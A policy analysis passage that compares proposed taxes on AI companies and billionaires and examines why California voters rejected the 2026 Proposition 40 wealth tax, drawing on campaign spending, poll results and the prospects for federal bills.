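| 5% wealth tax on billionaires | $230 billion to $440 billion | None directly | Probably modest | About 940 people, in any industry |
| 50% equity levy on AI companies | $35 billion in dividends | Indirect, through board seats | Probably large | All owners of AI companies |
| 3% tax on AI sales | $3 billion for each $100 billion of sales | Very small | Small | AI companies and their customers |
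| $18,000 per automated job | $18 billion for each million jobs | Strong | Slower adoption of AI | Employers that automate |
| Corporate tax one point higher | About $14 billion | Small | Some loss of investment | Shareholders in any industry, and some workers |
| Consumption tax of one point | Up to $200 billion | None directly | Small | Everyone who spends |

A wealth tax on founders works best for raising a large sum from people who can easily afford it. A consumption tax could raise as much without requiring valuations of private companies, but nearly every household would pay it. Only the tax on automated jobs would slow layoffs much, and it would be hard to justify while AI has displaced so few people. Michel warns in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that heavy taxes on AI would move its development offshore. That objection is stronger against the taxes on AI companies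 than against the broader taxes.

The options in the table have a procedural advantage over most rules for AI. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while other bills often need 60 votes in the Senate.

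## Why did California voters reject a billionaire tax, and what does that show?

The biggest test so far of whether a tax on founders can win votes came on 3 November 2026, when Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, by 52.8% to 47.2%. Billionaires spent $378 million to defeat it, and opponents as a whole outspent supporters by more than ten to one, according to Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*. Californians approved a different tax on the rich the same day, so the result does not simply show that they refuse to tax the rich.

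### Four measures on one ballot

| Measure | What it proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 40 | A one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth | Rejected, with 47.2% in favour |
| Proposition 41 | A rival measure whose text conflicted with Proposition 40 | Rejected |
| Proposition 42 | A ban on new state taxes on personal property | Passed, with about 51.3% in favour |
| Proposition 3 | An indefinite extension of a tax on incomes above about $371,000 | Passed |

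The figures for Proposition 40 are from 9 November, when the Associated Press (AP) called the race. By 20 November the "no" share was 52%, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026), so late ballots seem to have narrowed the gap slightly. Proposition 42's lead fell from eight points two days after the election to 2.6 points with about 96% of the votes counted, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026).

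Personal property means everything people own except real estate, so Proposition 42 protects shares, patents and savings. It also limits retroactive taxes, according to the California Secretary of State's *Prohibits New State Personal Property Taxes and Certain Retroactive State Taxes*. Proposition 40 relied on a residency date ten months before the vote so that founders who moved away would still owe the tax. Under Proposition 42, California could not use such a date again without another constitutional amendment. The ban would probably still let the state tax AI companies' sales, since that is not a tax on ownership, but it would probably block a state version of Sanders's equity levy.

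Proposition 42 also provided that if it conflicted with another measure on the same ballot, the one with fewer "yes" votes would be void. Proposition 40 therefore had to win a majority and get more "yes" votes than Proposition 42.

### Who paid for the campaigns

Sergey Brin of Google gave more than $100 million to Building a Better California, the main committee against the tax, which raised over $333 million. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, venture capitalist John Doerr and Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison also funded the opposition. *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes* (Kiernan, 2026) puts the whole effort at nearly $400 million. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reports that billionaires spent $159 million on Proposition 42. These totals overlap because the same committee fought the tax, Proposition 40,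 and backed the measures meant to nullify it.

The spending was small compared with the tax. Brin would have owed about $11.3 billion on his Alphabet shares if he still counted as a resident, so a $100 million donation would have been worth making if it raised the chance of defeating the tax by one percentage point. No individual supporter had nearly as much to gain from the measure.

The sponsor was SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, a union of hospital and clinic staff. Kiernan reports that the rival measures forced it to spend most of its available money on gathering signatures early in the year, leaving it little to spend on answering the advertising that followed. The Turlock Journal's *What we know about results in all 14 California ballot propositions* (2026) puts spending on all the state's measures at nearly $1 billion, a record.

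### What each side told voters

The union argued that Congress had cut about $100 billion of federal health funding over five years, and that taxing about 200 billionaires could replace it. In the *Argument in Favor of Proposition 40*, printed in the California Secretary of State's official voter guide, supporters called the tax "modest" and warned that hospitals would close without it.

Opponents said the tax would drive away people who pay nearly half of the state's income tax, and that a one-time tax could not pay for a permanent need. They told voters that a study by Stanford economists had found the tax would cost California $25 billion. That estimate, from the Hoover Institution, depends on the income tax losses being permanent.

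Their advertising focused on ordinary people's savings. Ads, text messages and mailers described the tax as a step towards taxing everyone's retirement accounts, and the campaign for Proposition 42 promoted that measure as protection for pensions. The campaign's argument in the California Secretary of State's *Argument in Favor of Proposition 42* was headed "Protect your retirement and life savings". The union called this a "billionaire-funded trick".

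Both sides exaggerated. Proposition 40 applied only to people worth more than $1 billion, so it would not have taxed ordinary pensions. But the union's claim that the tax "cannot be applied to anyone else" was also too strong, because two-thirds of the legislature could have lowered the threshold later. The risk of legislators extending the tax to ordinary pensions was small, because doing so would have been very unpopular.

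### Why Democrats disagreed

California's Democrats split over the measure. Governor Gavin Newsom, both parties' candidates for governor, the California Teachers Association and the state's Planned Parenthood organisation opposed it. Bernie Sanders held rallies for it across the state, and Ro Khanna, the nurses' union and the billionaire Tom Steyer also supported it. Ballotpedia's *California One Time Wealth Tax for State Funded Health Care Programs Initiative* also lists the state's Teamsters and a union of hotel and restaurant workers among the early supporters.

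The opponents had different reasons. Newsom thought billionaires would leave and the budget would suffer. Planned Parenthood's state president, Jodi Hicks, argued that health care needs stable funding and that the tax would make the problem worse. Clinics may also have had a quarrel with the union behind the tax, which was sponsoring Proposition 44, a measure on the same ballot to control how clinics spend money. Voters rejected that too. The teachers' union objected to how the tax measure divided the revenue.

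In June the union offered to cut the rate from 5% to 2%, which it estimated would raise about $40 billion instead of $100 billion. Newsom's office replied that the tax was still fundamentally flawed, and the talks failed. This suggests that the rate was not the main disagreement.

Newsom then endorsed Proposition 42 while calling for a national tax on billionaires. The two positions are consistent if only a national tax can work. But Yu and colleagues point out that the ban also stops Democrats who disliked only the wording of Proposition 40 from writing a better state tax on assets.

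### Which explanation fits the polls?

Two organisations each polled the measure twice: the Institute of Governmental Studies at Berkeley and the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC).

| Poll | Share voting yes |
|---|---|
| March, Berkeley | 52% |
| August, Berkeley | 48% |
| September, PPIC | 52% |
| Late September, NBC and Telemundo stations | 48% |
| October, PPIC | 46% |
| Result | 47.2% |

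Support for the tax was already fragile in the spring, when KQED's *California Voters Appear to Support a Billionaire Tax* (2026) described an expensive, uphill campaign ahead. Support fell only a few points after that, while opposition grew much more. Opposition was 41% in August (NBC Palm Springs, *California Voters Divided on Propositions 39 and 40, New Poll Finds*, 2026), 38% in late September with another 14% undecided (Political Wire, *Voters Back a Billionaire Tax, but Falls Short of Majority*, 2026), and 52% by late October (Bramwell, *Poll*, 2026). If every undecided voter in the September poll had chosen "no", the tax would have lost 52% to 48%, very close to the actual result.

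This pattern fits the view that money decided the vote, since the advertising may have persuaded people who had no firm opinion. But undecided voters often reject ballot measures anyway, because a "no" keeps things as they are. Money also did not decide every vote on the ballot, since Proposition 41 lost despite having the same billionaire backers as Proposition 42.

The polls are less clear on how many voters feared that billionaires would leave. Brin and Larry Page had begun cutting ties with the state, which made the warning that billionaires would leave believable. Mark Zuckerberg, who had announced a move, later promised to stay for eight years, and Meta agreed to help him pay the tax while keeping his stake, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). That weakened the warning, though the arrangement applied to only one founder.

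AP's survey of voters fits the message about savings better. Most people under 30 voted for the tax, while roughly seven in ten of those aged 65 and over voted against it. About half of voters with household incomes below $100,000 supported it, compared with about four in ten of those with higher incomes. Since hardly any of these people could have owed the tax as written, many opponents must have been worried about something else. Older voters have the most savings to worry about, but they also tend to be more conservative, so the age gap does not prove that the advertisements worked.

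Some voters may have disliked using one-time money for a lasting need. Proposition 3 offered schools and health care a permanent source of revenue, and it passed. But it also taxed income instead of assets and extended an existing tax, so any of these differences could explain the result.

Confusion over the rival measures seems to have mattered more in September than in November. In PPIC's September poll, 52% of likely voters supported Proposition 40, and likely voters also favoured the two measures that could cancel it, according to LAist's *California billionaires tax has slim lead in new poll* (2026). If a majority supported a ban on the tax, some people must have backed both the tax and the ban. In November the "yes" shares for Propositions 40 and 42 added up to about 98.5%, a result that was possible without anyone voting for both. Some people probably did, but voters as a whole had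 become more consistent.

Several of these explanations could be right at once, because the result was close. The tax would have won a majority if 2.8% of voters had switched sides, so any influence that moved that many voters could have decided the vote. The polls cannot separate effects that small.

### Other taxes on the rich did better

Dan Walters, a veteran commentator on state politics, places the result in a long tradition of Californians rejecting or limiting taxes (Walters, 2026, *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*). But voters also passed Proposition 3, and they had approved the same high-income tax in 2012 and 2016, which is evidence against his view. LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes* (2026) counts five tax questions on the ballot and describes the answers as mixed signals.

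Other states also taxed high incomes in 2026. Washington's voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's voters adopted higher rates on higher incomes, including 8.4% above $1 million. The legislatures of Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island approved new taxes on incomes above $1 million. Income taxes are familiar and avoid the valuation disputes that a tax on private companies would cause. But these taxes, which voters seem most willing to accept, tax founders lightly.

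Proposition 40 reserved no money for displaced workers, so California's vote also did not test a tax meant to support them. It did not test a national tax either, which founders could not avoid by moving from California to Nevada.

### The union's plan for 2028

Dave Regan, the president of the health workers' union, says the union will put a tax back on the ballot in 2028 if the legislature does not find another way to replace the federal money. The new measure would have to repeal Proposition 42 as well as create the tax. The repeal would be more of a political obstacle than a legal one. Proposition 40 was already a constitutional amendment, and voters can change the constitution by a simple majority, but opponents could say that the union wanted to remove a protection for people's savings.

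Wesley Hussey, a political scientist at California State University, Sacramento, doubts that progressives will soon see a more favourable electorate than in 2026. But younger voters, who supported the tax, usually make up more of the electorate in presidential years. The new governor opposed Proposition 40 during the campaign, so the union may again face opposition from the state's leading Democrat.

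### What national polls suggest

Most Americans say they want to tax the rich more. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in January 2020, 64% agreed that the very rich should contribute an extra share of their total wealth each year to support public programmes. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 63% wanted higher taxes on large companies and 58% wanted higher taxes on household incomes above $400,000.

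Californians' answers show why such figures may not turn into votes. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that majorities in the state want lower taxes for themselves and higher state taxes on the wealthy, and that a majority worry AI will worsen inequality. People who hold all these views can support a billionaire tax until a campaign persuades them that it might one day apply to them.

In a June 2026 poll of working-class voters reported by Common Dreams, 73% feared that AI would cause job losses, and 85% supported large-scale retraining and apprenticeships for workers whose jobs it changes. The progressive group Working Families Power commissioned the poll, so its wording may have favoured those answers. Supporting retraining also doesn't mean supporting a particular tax to pay for it.

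### The bills in Congress after the midterms

Democrats did well in the midterm elections, but that does little for the federal bills in the short term. The Sanders wealth tax, his AI fund and the House tax on AI companies will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. President Trump can then veto them until January 2029, even if they pass through budget reconciliation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

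A public stake in AI companies has a slightly better chance of becoming law than a wealth tax, because Trump has spoken favourably of giving the public "pieces" of them, though he has not endorsed the 50% levy. Smaller measures that cost companies nothing, such as the bipartisan tax credit for training staff, look more likely to pass before 2029.

The 2028 presidential campaign may matter more than the next Congress. Newsom, who may run, wants a national minimum tax, while Khanna and Sanders want a 5% annual wealth tax. All three agree that the federal government should tax billionaires more, so Democrats nationally may argue more about how to do it than whether to.

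### What AI leaders say and what they fund

Some of the industry's leaders say they want to share the gains. When Sam Altman met Sanders in June 2026, he agreed that the public should have a stake in AI. Agreeing to that principle is much less than agreeing to give the state half of OpenAI's shares, with voting rights. Neither Altman's agreement nor Dario Amodei's suggested 3% levy costs a company anything until Congress acts.

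The industry has spent most of its political money on other causes. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI regulation, entered 2026 with $70 million. Its main donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The committee spent more than $1 million each on several Democratic candidates for the House, including Melissa Bean, who beat a progressive in an Illinois primary, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his primary. It also spent over $960,000 on James Kingston, a Republican who won his primary in Georgia.

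Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who proposed an "AI dividend", but the group objected to his state AI safety law, not to the dividend. Its spending is therefore weak evidence that AI companies oppose sharing the gains, though it helps candidates who are less likely to impose anything on the industry. The industry is also divided. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation.

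Representative Greg Casar wants Democrats to refuse money from Leading the Future, and predicts that it will become toxic to voters. He argues that the party could win over voters even without getting all the money. Proposition 40 is a discouraging precedent for him, because California's billionaires spent more than five times as much on one state campaign as Leading the Future had at the start of the year. But Casar needs to persuade only members of Congress, who can refuse donations themselves, while the union had to persuade millions of people to change the state constitution.

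The founders' spending in California is clearer evidence, because Brin and the other donors paid to defeat a tax on their own wealth and to ban future ones. Some may still favour sharing the gains through a national tax or a public fund, but they did not use the campaign to put such an alternative on the ballot.

### The trouble with promising the money

Earmarking makes a tax more appealing to voters because they can see what they would get for it. Proposition 40 reserved most of its revenue for health care and barred the state from using the money to replace existing funding, according to the California Secretary of State's *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*. Opponents exaggerated when they told voters that there were "no safeguards" on the spending, but the legislature could have amended the measure.

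A ban on replacing existing funding is also difficult to enforce. Suppose the state spends $50 billion of its own money on a health programme and would have raised that to $55 billion next year. If it instead keeps its own spending at $50 billion and adds $5 billion from the new tax, it has not cut anything, but the programme gets the same $55 billion it would have received without the tax. To enforce the ban, a court would have to decide how much legislators would have spent without the tax.

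Earmarking a tax for one group can also turn others against it. California's constitution normally guarantees schools a share of the state's general revenue, roughly 40% in a typical year. On $100 billion of revenue, that might have come to $40 billion, but Proposition 40 exempted its revenue from the guarantee and had schools and food assistance share 10%. Opponents estimated that schools would lose $3 billion a year. The exemption was necessary to keep 90% of the money for health care, but it gave the teachers' union a strong reason to oppose the measure.

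Displaced workers would have to compete for money with hospitals and schools, which have unions, professional associations and millions of users who already depend on them. People who lose their jobs to AI are scattered across many employers, and those who never get a first job have no union to speak for them. Revenue from the new taxes in Washington and Colorado will also go to education, health care and other services.

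The House bill's public jobs have a more natural sponsor in the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees, a large public workers' union that supports the bill and could gain members from the new jobs. The bill's trust fund would reserve the money for the programme, but a later Congress could change the law. No comparable organisation backs retraining grants or wage insurance. If the California union returns in 2028 and wants to include displaced workers, it will have to give them part of the money it seeks for health care or ask voters for a higher tax.
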